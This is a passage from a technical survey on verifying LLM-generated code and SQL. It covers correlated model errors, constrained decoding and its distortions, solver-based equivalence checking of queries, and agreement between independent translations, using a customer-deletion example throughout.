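A generator and a checker can also fail together because they are built on the same model. If the model tends to interpret "have not ordered since January" as a comparison of dates, it may omit customers with no order date from both the query and the postcondition. The query then passes the check because both contain the same error. A judge model can make the same mistake when it compares a back-translation with the request.

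The checker may also copy an error from the generator's output. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code did not close the gap. Both rates are low, partly because the researchers selected the faults that were hardest to expose.

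Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

But models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where chance would give 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so better models may not be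 more independent. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In code, all six models that Councilman and colleagues prompted misread the file-copying request in the same way, possibly because that reading is the default in Ansible's copy module.

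A majority vote can select a shared mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times for a specification of a small programming task. The most common wrong version appeared eight times and the correct one only five. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select it.

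*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting among programs remains when their failures are correlated. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. About 66% of program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than independence would predict. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because the study used problems with precise instructions and a single correct behaviour.

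Partly independent checks are still useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs. This time, AI agents wrote the programs, which determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran 48 of the programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

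Many of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. The programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they should have computed the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Majority votes among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

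## What constrained decoding guarantees and what it leaves open

Constrained decoding avoids the undecidable questions by checking only the form of an output. While the model is still writing, a program can quickly check whether the text follows the grammar of SQL or has the fields an API requires. The model then never produces malformed output that someone would have to detect or repair.

### How the mask works

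At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a filter, known as a mask, before the pick. The developer supplies the rules, usually as a grammar or a JSON schema. JSON is a common format for structured data, and a schema lists the fields a JSON message must have and the kinds of values they may hold. The software then follows these steps:

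1. It compiles the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a set of states. The state records what matters for the next token, such as a bracket that is still open.
2. It works out which tokens are legal in the current state. A token is legal if at least one continuation after it leads to a complete, valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again.
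4. It picks a token, moves the automaton to its next state and starts again from step 2. The token that ends the output is legal only when the text is complete.

Suppose the shop's software accepts a message with one field, "action", whose value must be "keep" or "delete". When the model reaches the value, it assigns a probability of 60% to "delete", 30% to "remove" and 10% to "keep". The mask eliminates "remove", which raises "delete" to 86% and "keep" to 14%.

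Let the language *L* be the set of all complete texts that follow the rules. The mask keeps the unfinished output inside the prefix language, which *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) defines as the set of all texts that are in *L* or can be extended to a text in *L*. An ordinary compiler can't test whether a text is in the prefix language, because it checks complete programs and would reject almost every unfinished one.

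A model's tokens don't match the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a bracket and a comma, while another contains half a keyword. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool that computes in advance which sequences of grammar symbols the tokens can form. The paper reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

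### Column names and types

SQL's grammar allows any well-formed column name, whether or not the column exists. To exclude invented names, the automaton also needs the database schema, which lists the tables and their columns. After "DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_", it would then allow only tokens that lead to last_order and would block last_purchase. A SELECT query is harder to constrain because it names the columns before the table, so the automaton has to keep track of those columns and then allow only tables that contain them.

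Programming languages such as TypeScript also have type rules, which stop a program from using, say, a number where it needs text. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, the variable num holds a number and the unfinished program ends with "parseInt(num", but the function parseInt expects text. A mask based on grammar alone would let the model close the bracket here, and the program would not compile. Their automaton tracks each variable's type, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and lets the model continue with ".toString()".

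Mündler and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters, using TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Their automaton covered only part of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the mask only to regenerate the others. This meant the mask could not make the results worse. When the models wrote new programs, compile errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect grammar-only mask would have removed at most 9% and 5%, because nearly all the errors were type errors.

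The table shows four of the models on HumanEval, with 636 programs each.

| Model | Compile errors without mask | With type mask | Programs that pass the tests without mask | With type mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The mask reduced compile errors much more than it improved correctness. With the mask on, about 116 of Qwen's 636 programs still failed the tests, and all but two of those compiled. The gain in correctness was larger when the models repaired programs that didn't compile, with the share of correct results rising by a relative 37%. The mask also made generation 39% to 52% slower.

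These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer type errors in programs this short. A coding agent can also run the compiler and fix the errors it reports. The mask is likely to help most with languages that are rare in training data, such as a company's own configuration language.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees only that the output belongs to *L*, provided the model finishes its output and the software implements the rules correctly.

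Queries A and B from the deletion example both belong to *L* because each is a grammatical DELETE command that names an existing table and column and compares a date with a date. "DELETE FROM accounts", which empties the table, also belongs to *L*. *L* depends on SQL and the shop's database, not on what the manager types, so constrained decoding allows every token in query A even if the manager wanted query B.

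A developer can make the rules stricter. If a reporting tool allows only SELECT queries and blocks functions that change data, its queries can't delete anything, even if the model misreads a question. A rule that every DELETE must have a condition is weaker, because "WHERE true" satisfies it and still deletes every row. Rules specific to one request, such as "include customers who have never ordered", require a specification extracted from that request.

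A mask can also hide a problem that an error message would have revealed. Suppose the manager asks to delete customers who have not *logged in* since January, but the database doesn't record logins. Without a mask, the model might invent a column called last_login, and the query would fail with an error. With a mask that allows only existing columns, the model may use last_order instead, and the query would run and delete the wrong customers. Developers can reduce this risk by making the mask also allow a response that says the request can't be carried out.

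The guarantee also fails if the output never finishes. Most of the compile errors that remained in Mündler and colleagues' tests came from endless loops. In one, CodeLlama started to write a sort call on a number, the mask steered it to ".toString" instead, and it kept adding operations until it ran out of time or tokens. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that such loops also occur with JSON schemas, more often in smaller models. An application therefore has to treat a cut-off output as a failure.

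Also, not all tools implement the rules correctly. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 JSON schemas from real software and tested six constrained decoding systems on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the system accepted it and the model's output complied with it.

| Source of the schemas | No mask | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
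| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10 to 30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30 to 100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100 to 500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

The first three columns of results use a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The benchmark is also hosted by the Guidance project, which scored best on most measures. OpenAI's low figures mainly reflect schemas its system refused. When it accepted a schema, the output complied in 92% to 100% of cases. Developers can easily notice a refusal, but if a system accepts a schema and ignores part of it, they may wrongly assume the output complies. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid message in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. The tools have changed since these tests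 in January 2025, but a developer can still check the finished message with an ordinary schema validator, which takes almost no time or computing power.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask can also change which legal output the model produces. Suppose a model starts its output with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time. It continues legally 1% of the time after "a" and 90% of the time after "b".

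| First token | Probability | Chance of a legal continuation | Both together | Share of legal outputs | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| b | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90.9% | 10% |

Without a mask, 9.9% of outputs are legal, and about 91% of those start with "b". A system could reproduce this distribution by generating without a mask until an output is legal, which would take about ten attempts on average. With a mask, the model instead picks "a" 90% of the time, because both first tokens have a legal continuation and the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. After "a", the mask forces the model into the continuation that had a probability of only 1%.

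Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a 1 followed by any four binary digits. With the mask on, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Starting with 0 was consistent with the request, but once the model did so, the grammar forced it to produce 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

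To get the right distribution, the software has to multiply each next token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained from that token, would produce a legal output. Park and colleagues call this chance "expected future grammaticality". An ordinary mask in effect treats it as 1 for every legal token, even when the true value is tiny. Calculating it exactly is generally impractical because the software would have to add up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

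Their method, ASAp, estimates the values from repeated samples. In the example above, it starts like an ordinary mask, with a value of 1 for both tokens. Suppose the first sample starts with "a". The mask then has to remove 99% of the probability at the next step, so ASAp lowers the value for "a" to 0.01. The weights for the next sample are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "a" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "b", which gives "b" a 92% chance. Once a sample has started with "b", ASAp lowers the value for "b" to 0.9, and the chance of "b" settles at the correct 91%.

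Park and colleagues proved that ASAp converges on the right distribution, but it can be slow. With Mistral-7B, the distribution had barely improved on some of their 36 tasks after 2,000 samples each. Matching the model's own distribution also only helps if the model tends to be right. On one programming task, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and the ordinary mask 12 times, but on another, ASAp gave a correct program 69 times and the mask 363 times.

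Researchers have since looked for corrections that need less computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs, so that the model can learn to avoid starts that lead to bad endings. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion remains under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, and calculates the exact correction for some simple kinds of grammar.

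Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask never makes a correct answer less likely, provided the rules allow that answer and the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. The mask divides the probability of each legal output by the share of probability it kept at each step, and these shares are never greater than 1. The example is consistent with this proof, since the chance of a legal output starting with "b" rises from 9% to 10%. But the chance of a legal output starting with "a" rises from 0.9% to 90%. If "b" is right, the mask slightly improves on a single free attempt, but most outputs are now legal and wrong, whereas without the mask most would have been illegal and the software would have rejected them.

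The distortion is small when the model already gives nearly all its probability to legal tokens. In Mündler and colleagues' tests with the smallest Gemma model, the first token picked was legal 99.4% of the time. But blocking a single token can still change the meaning of the output. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that starts to write "89,000" where the rules allow only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000". In a payment request, the message would be valid, but the amount would be ten times too high.

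### Whether format rules harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter format rules did more harm. Will Kurt, in a reply that Geng and colleagues summarise, blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues' tests supported Kurt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 82% to 84% of a set of school maths problems with a mask, compared with 80% without one.

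Asking a model for a format and enforcing that format may each reduce accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on maths, science and logic questions. Six open-weight models answered 61.5% correctly when they could write freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The request therefore reduced accuracy more than the mask did, and the mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%.

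Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when they answered in JSON. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 percentage points lower in maths when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the grammar without giving an answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output was mostly in JSON.

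Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses in experiments that mostly asked for JSON in the prompt, without a mask. On difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result for Haiku came from a different task, which asked for little more than the reasoning and the answer. Fan's prompt required a long message with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and Haiku often reached the length limit before it finished. On competition problems, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

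Nguyen and colleagues compared outputs with and without a mask while keeping the prompt and format the same. Across eleven open-weight models, the mask matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains came from rules that contained information about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only four-letter answers. A similar rule could help with an API call if the developer knows that account numbers have eight digits, but it can't identify which account the user meant.

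The dispute matters most when the format leaves no room to reason. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model that can't write out intermediate steps is limited to comparatively simple computations when its grammar allows only a finite set of outputs. Their method, CRANE, adds rules to the grammar that allow free reasoning before the constrained part. In an extreme case from Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer through a function call. It wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

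Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, have the model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the constrained output with the draft in its context. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. With an ordinary mask, it returned 27, the intermediate value of 2*x* − 1. With a draft, it returned the correct answer, 14. Both outputs were valid JSON. Across six small and medium-sized models and four sets of problems, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

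Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method on their open-weight models. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but used about twice as many tokens. Letting the models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points compared with 6.8, but made results significantly worse in 11 of the 72.

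## Equivalence checking by searching for an input that separates two programs

Constrained decoding accepts both query A and query B from the deletion example, because both are valid SQL. An equivalence checker can tell them apart by building a table on which they do different things. One row is enough:

| Customer | last_order | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NULL | keeps | removes |

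This table is a counterexample, so the two queries are not equivalent. A fixed test database may contain no such row, but an equivalence checker creates the necessary data.

### How a solver finds the counterexample

A checker can't try every possible table, since a single date column already allows more than three million values. *VeriEQL* instead turns the search into a logic problem for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied and gives an example when it can. Klopfenstein and colleagues, who built their tool SpotIt on top of VeriEQL, explain the method with two queries on a table R:

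```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Suppose the table has at most one row. The checker then writes down three sets of constraints:

1. The table contains a symbolic row, which has variables where an ordinary row has values. Its id is *x*₁.
2. Each query has a symbolic result. For the query with "id > 1", the result is a row with the value *x*₃. If *x*₁ > 1, this row exists and *x*₃ = *x*₁. If *x*₁ ≤ 1, the result is empty. The query with "id > 2" has the same constraints with *x*₄ and the number 2.
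3. The two results must differ.

The only solution is *x*₁ = 2. If the table's only row has id 2, the "id > 1" query returns it and the "id > 2" query returns nothing. With a smaller id, both queries return nothing, and with a larger id, both return the row. If the constraints had no solution, the solver would have proved that the queries agree on every table with at most one row.

The row in the deletion example needs two variables, a date *d* and a variable *n* that is true if the date is missing and false otherwise. Query A removes the row if *n* is false and *d* is before 1 January 2026. Query B removes it if *n* is true or *d* is before 1 January 2026. The two differ exactly when *n* is true, so the solver returns a row whose date is NULL. If the database schema forbids NULL in that column, the checker adds the constraint that *n* is false, and no solution remains. Checking one row is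 enough for tables of any size because both queries test each row separately.

Queries that count, sort or combine rows can return the same results on one-row tables but different results on larger ones. SpotIt therefore starts with one row per table and adds one at a time, up to five. It stops at the first difference, which keeps the counterexamples small enough for a person to read. Each solver call can run for up to 600 seconds, but SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a difference.

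The tool then runs both queries on the counterexample in a real database, because its logical model of SQL isn't exact. This step confirmed 93% to 96% of the counterexamples. In one that failed, a query sorted two posts by view count, but both counts were missing. VeriEQL's model kept the posts in their original order, while the database system SQLite swapped them.

SpotIt also covers more of SQL than VeriEQL did. VeriEQL stored a date as a single number, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year. SpotIt uses separate numbers for the year, month and day, with constraints that rule out dates such as 31 April. This change and similar additions for text raised the share of query pairs the tool could translate from about 85% to about 95%.

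### SpotIt's results on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues collected the queries that ten text-to-SQL methods produced for 1,533 BIRD questions. For each query that had passed on BIRD's test database, they searched for a database on which it and the reference query returned different results. They also ran the other methods' queries for the same question on each database they found. The table shows five of the ten methods, with their ranks in brackets.

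| Method | BIRD's test database | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3% (1) | 58.8% (3) | 57.8% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.8% (1) | 59.1% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.9% (6) | 55.0% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.5% (2) | 59.0% (2) |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% (10) | 51.4% (10) | 51.0% (10) |

Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and by up to one point more with shared counterexamples. The paper's introduction gives a fall of 11.3% to 14.2%, which doesn't quite match its results table. For CSC-SQL, 207 of the 1,094 accepted queries (19%) differed from the reference.

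SpotIt can also miss differences. When it runs out of time or can't translate a query, it returns no counterexample and the query still passes. The five-row limit seems to matter less, because allowing a second row revealed many more differences but allowing more than three added few. On 135 questions from the harder Spider 2.0, SpotIt could handle only 51% of GPT-5's accepted queries, but it still separated 8 of the 57 from their references. About half of the unsupported queries on that benchmark used window functions, which compute values such as a row's rank among other rows.

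A generated query can differ from the reference without being wrong. The researchers inspected counterexamples for 50 of CSC-SQL's queries and found that the reference query was faulty in more than half of cases, the generated query was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%.

One of the faulty references answers a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database records normal levels as "-" or "+-", and the reference query contains this condition:

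```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the reference query's condition excludes only patients marked "-". Both the reference query and the generated query return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. SpotIt's counterexample has a single patient marked "+-", whom the reference query wrongly includes. All ten methods produced queries that differ from this reference.

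The generated queries also had real errors. One was supposed to find the college of a person named Katy with a particular major, but it left out the condition on the major. It gives the right answer only if no Katy has a different major.

The earlier question about male patients with Behcet disease is one ambiguous case. The reference query counts examinations and the generated query counts patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's database. Their results differ if one patient has two matching examinations, because the reference query counts that patient twice. The solver can produce a database where this happens, but it can't determine which number the user wants.

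On 36 questions, all ten methods produced queries that passed BIRD's test but differed from the annotator's reference query. The researchers found that the reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and all ten methods were wrong in two. So when many methods contradict one annotator, the annotator is usually wrong, but the two shared errors show that unanimous agreement isn't proof.

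### Keeping the counterexamples realistic

To show that two queries differ, a solver may produce a database that could never exist in practice. In a follow-up, Klopfenstein and colleagues limited the search with rules drawn from each database's contents, such as "this column is never NULL" or "this number lies between these limits". A program found 6,264 candidate rules in BIRD's 11 databases. The researchers then used GPT-5.1 to select the rules that should also hold for new data, which left 1,916.

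With these rules, the ten methods scored 6 to 9 points lower than under BIRD's own marking. Without the rules, they scored 9 to 12 points lower in the same series of tests. More than a quarter of the larger drop therefore came from databases that the rules exclude.

Some of the excluded differences concern NULL. For a question about the average build-up speed of a football team, the generated query uses SQL's average function, which ignores missing values, while the reference divides the total by the count of all rows. The results differ only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in BIRD's data. Under the rule "never NULL", the two queries are equivalent.

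A rule drawn from existing data can also hide a real error. One BIRD question concerns districts where the average income "exceeds $8000". The reference query wrongly includes districts with an average of exactly 8,000, but the lowest average in the test database is 8,110. A rule setting 8,110 as the minimum would have kept the solver from detecting the mistake. GPT-5.1 relaxed this limit, and the solver found the difference.

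The shop's database raises the same problem. If every customer has ordered at least once so far, the program would propose the rule that last_order is never NULL, and queries A and B would count as equivalent. Only the shop knows whether the rule will stay true, and Klopfenstein and colleagues let the user decide which rules to use.

### Judges that can overrule the reference

SpotIt treats the reference query as correct, so a faulty reference leads it to penalise right answers. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the question more weight, using a language model in two roles. A "prover" is given the question, the database information and the generated query, but not the reference, and decides whether the query answers the question. A "refuter" then compares the generated query with the reference and looks for reasons to overturn the prover's approval. It can reject the generated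 query, declare the reference faulty or accept both queries as readings of an ambiguous question.

The prover runs only when the two queries return different results on the test database. When the results match, only the refuter runs, and it checks whether the match is a coincidence.

To measure how well such judges work, the researchers collected expert verdicts on 585 generated queries. Two experts judged each query, and only cases where both experts agreed were kept. The table compares several methods with the experts, and every method that needs a model uses OpenAI's o3. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

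| Method | Basis of the verdict | Kappa | Same verdict as experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | same results on one database | 26% | 56% |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | model decides whether the query is equivalent to the reference | 12% | 42% |
| FLEX | model sees the full context, including the reference | 57% | 79% |
| ROSE, prover only | model judges the query without the reference | 61% | 85% |
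| ROSE | prover and refuter | 80% | 92% |

LLM-SQL-Solver probably scores so low because it tests whether a query is equivalent to the reference, which the experts didn't require. A query can answer the question well without being equivalent. ROSE's advantage also depends on the model, since its kappa fell to 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may do better, but agreement on ordinary queries could be lower, because dropping the queries on which the experts disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases.

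ROSE can also help clean up benchmarks. With o3, it was correct on 84% of the references it called faulty and 91% of the questions it called ambiguous. These figures don't show how many faulty references or ambiguous questions it missed.

The choice of standard can raise or lower a score. SpotIt rechecks only accepted queries, so it can only lower a method's score. ROSE also rechecks rejected queries, and it raised GPT-5's score on 500 BIRD questions from 56% to 89%. Much of that gap comes from faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions, but the higher figure depends on how o3 interpreted each question. Anyone can check a solver's counterexample without relying on a model's interpretation, by running both queries on it and comparing the results.

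A model can also imitate the solver's search. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o make up a small database, work through both queries on it, then change the database and try again. They combined this with a step that rewrites nested queries into a simpler form. The model then correctly identified 95% of equivalent pairs, up from 61%, but only 84% of non-equivalent pairs, down from 90%. With 80 pairs of each kind, false acceptances rose from 8 to 13. For a destructive command such as a deletion, the harm from those extra false acceptances could outweigh the benefit of recognising more equivalent pairs.

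Developers may also disagree about what counts as the same result. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates counterexamples and lets the developer choose whether duplicate rows matter. For example, a duplicate row is harmless in a list of customers to delete but not in a list of payments.

### Comparing candidates without a reference

A shop manager who types a request has no reference query to check against, so a system can have the model write several candidate queries and search for tables on which they differ. Suppose the model writes five queries for the deletion request, three equivalent to A and two equivalent to B. The solver finds the one-row table, on which the two groups give different results, and the system does not run the deletion yet. It can then ask the manager what should happen to a customer who has never ordered.

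Searching for an input on which two queries return different results works better than comparing their wording, which often differs without affecting the results. It is also stricter than comparing their results on the current data, because queries that return the same result now may differ on other data.

Candidates can disagree even when none of them is wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that several translations of an ambiguous sentence can all be faithful to it without being equivalent. Choosing the largest group of candidates would then be a guess at the user's intent. In the deletion example, a three-to-two vote would keep the customers without orders, although the literal wording favours removing them.

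For ordinary programs, the usual method is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs, because the test only checks whether the programs agree. Compiler developers use this method by compiling the same source code with two compilers and checking that the resulting programs behave the same way.

Whether random testing finds a difference between two programs depends heavily on the range its inputs come from. In Lahiri's example of removing duplicates, one program keeps one copy of each number and the other drops repeated numbers entirely, so they agree on every list without repeats. Only about one in 100,000 lists of five random numbers between 1 and a million contains a repeat, compared with about 96% of lists of five random numbers between 1 and 5. Random testing can easily miss a difference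 that needs a particular input, such as an income of exactly 8,000, whereas a solver can work out that value from the two programs.

Wang, Pradel and Liu used differential testing to compare AI-written patches with human fixes, and could classify fewer than a third of the differing patches as certainly wrong. A system that treated every difference as an error would therefore probably raise many false alarms. A system also can't compare programs that act on the outside world, such as payment scripts, by running them on real accounts, so it needs a copy of the data or a simulated payment service.

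Some requests come with a reference program. If a user asks a model to make existing code faster, the original code defines the right behaviour. Equivalence to the original is close to what the user wants, unless the original has a bug that the user would like to remove. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Alive2, a tool that can check whether an optimised version of low-level code keeps the meaning of the original.

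### Requiring independent translations to agree

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Automated Reasoning checks, a public Amazon Web Services service that uses agreement between translations. The service checks a chatbot's statements against a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. It doesn't check code or database queries, but the same method could apply to a specification translated from a user's request.

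An, Bayless and colleagues describe the process in a later version of the paper. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which people can review. When the chatbot gives an answer, three models separately translate it into premises and conclusions. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the visitor can enter. A solver then compares the translations. By default, all three must support a claim before the service checks it against the policy.

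If the translations disagree, the service returns two of them with a case that fits one but not the other. Suppose one model translates "at least $50" as "more than $50". A case where a visitor has exactly $50 and can't enter fits that translation but contradicts the correct one. This case has the same role as the one-row table in the deletion example.

The researchers tested the service three times on each of 563 answers, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these, and the service should have rejected it in the other 558.

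| Rule | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

Agreement cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds but also cut correct ones by nearly half, so an approved answer was only slightly more likely to be right. The paper's "soundness" figure of more than 99% is based on wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Amazon accepts the many refusals because its customers can revise a refused answer or send the case to a human agent.

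If three translations each independently led to a wrong approval 4.8% of the time, all three would do so for about one in 9,000 wrong answers. The actual rate was about one in 56. The translations share at least one source of error, the policy rules, which nobody had corrected in this test. If a rule is wrong, three perfect translations of the answer can all lead to a wrong approval.

In a small test with an airline's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals then fell from two to none out of 18, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers had seen some of the test questions while they worked, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

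### When candidates agree on the wrong action

The tests of correlated errors showed that models often make the same mistakes. If all five candidate queries omit customers without orders, the solver finds no difference between them, and the system deletes the wrong set of accounts without warning.

Two programs can also agree on every input up to a size limit and differ on larger ones. Suppose one query returns the 10 highest-spending customers and another returns the top 20. Both return everyone when the customer table has five or fewer rows. A checker limited to five rows therefore finds no counterexample, even though the queries differ once the table has 11 rows.

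Comparing only a solver's final verdicts is weaker still. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that two logical translations can lead to the same verdict without being equivalent. Suppose a shop's refund policy covers purchases up to 30 days old, and one translation of a customer's claim gives the age as 20 days while another gives 25. Both lead to the verdict "eligible", although at most one is right. Comparing the translations would reveal this discrepancy, but a vote on the verdicts would not.

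*FOL-Proof* (2026) reduces the risk of shared model errors by using fixed linguistic rules, rather than a language model, to derive the possible readings of a sentence. It accepts a model's logical translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of these readings, and it reports separately when the analysis is incomplete or the solver can't decide. The rules work from the same sentence as the model, so if that sentence has several permitted readings, matching one doesn't show that the user meant it.

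## Extracting a specification from the request and testing the action against it

Testing candidate queries against a specification written from the request, and not from the code, can reveal a mistake that comparing the queries with one another can't, because they all share it.

### From single tests to complete specifications

Lahiri orders specifications from partial to complete. A test gives one input with its expected output. A runtime assertion is a condition that software checks every time the program runs. A proved contract is a similar condition in a language such as Dafny or Verus, where a program verifier tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. The most complete are specifications in domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of task. Software can generate the program from such a specification.

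| Specification | Version for the deletion request | What a pass guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | with the four sample customers, 2 and 3 remain | the right result on that one table | leaves all other tables unchecked |
| Runtime assertion | compare the table before and after each deletion | this particular run met the condition | slows each run and finds errors only when they occur |
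| Proved contract | the same condition for every possible table | no input can break the condition | needs a special language, a fuller specification and a proof |
| Domain-specific language | a rule such as "remove accounts inactive since 1 January" | the generated code follows the rule | someone has to build the language and its generator |

The levels support one another, since a test can expose a faulty assertion and an assertion can later become part of a proof. Tests and assertions work in any common programming language, so a team can use them without changing its tools. Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests for cases where programs written by different models would behave differently. For the deletion request, one such case is a customer who has never ordered. The TiCoder system shows users tests of this kind so they can pick out the correct ones.

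### A postcondition for the deletion request

Suppose the software keeps a list of the accounts before the deletion and another of the accounts after it. A postcondition in the programming language Python could look like this:

```python
def must_go(account):
    if account.last_order is None:
        return True        # customers who have never ordered
    return account.last_order < date(2026, 1, 1)

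for account in before:
    assert (account not in after) == must_go(account)

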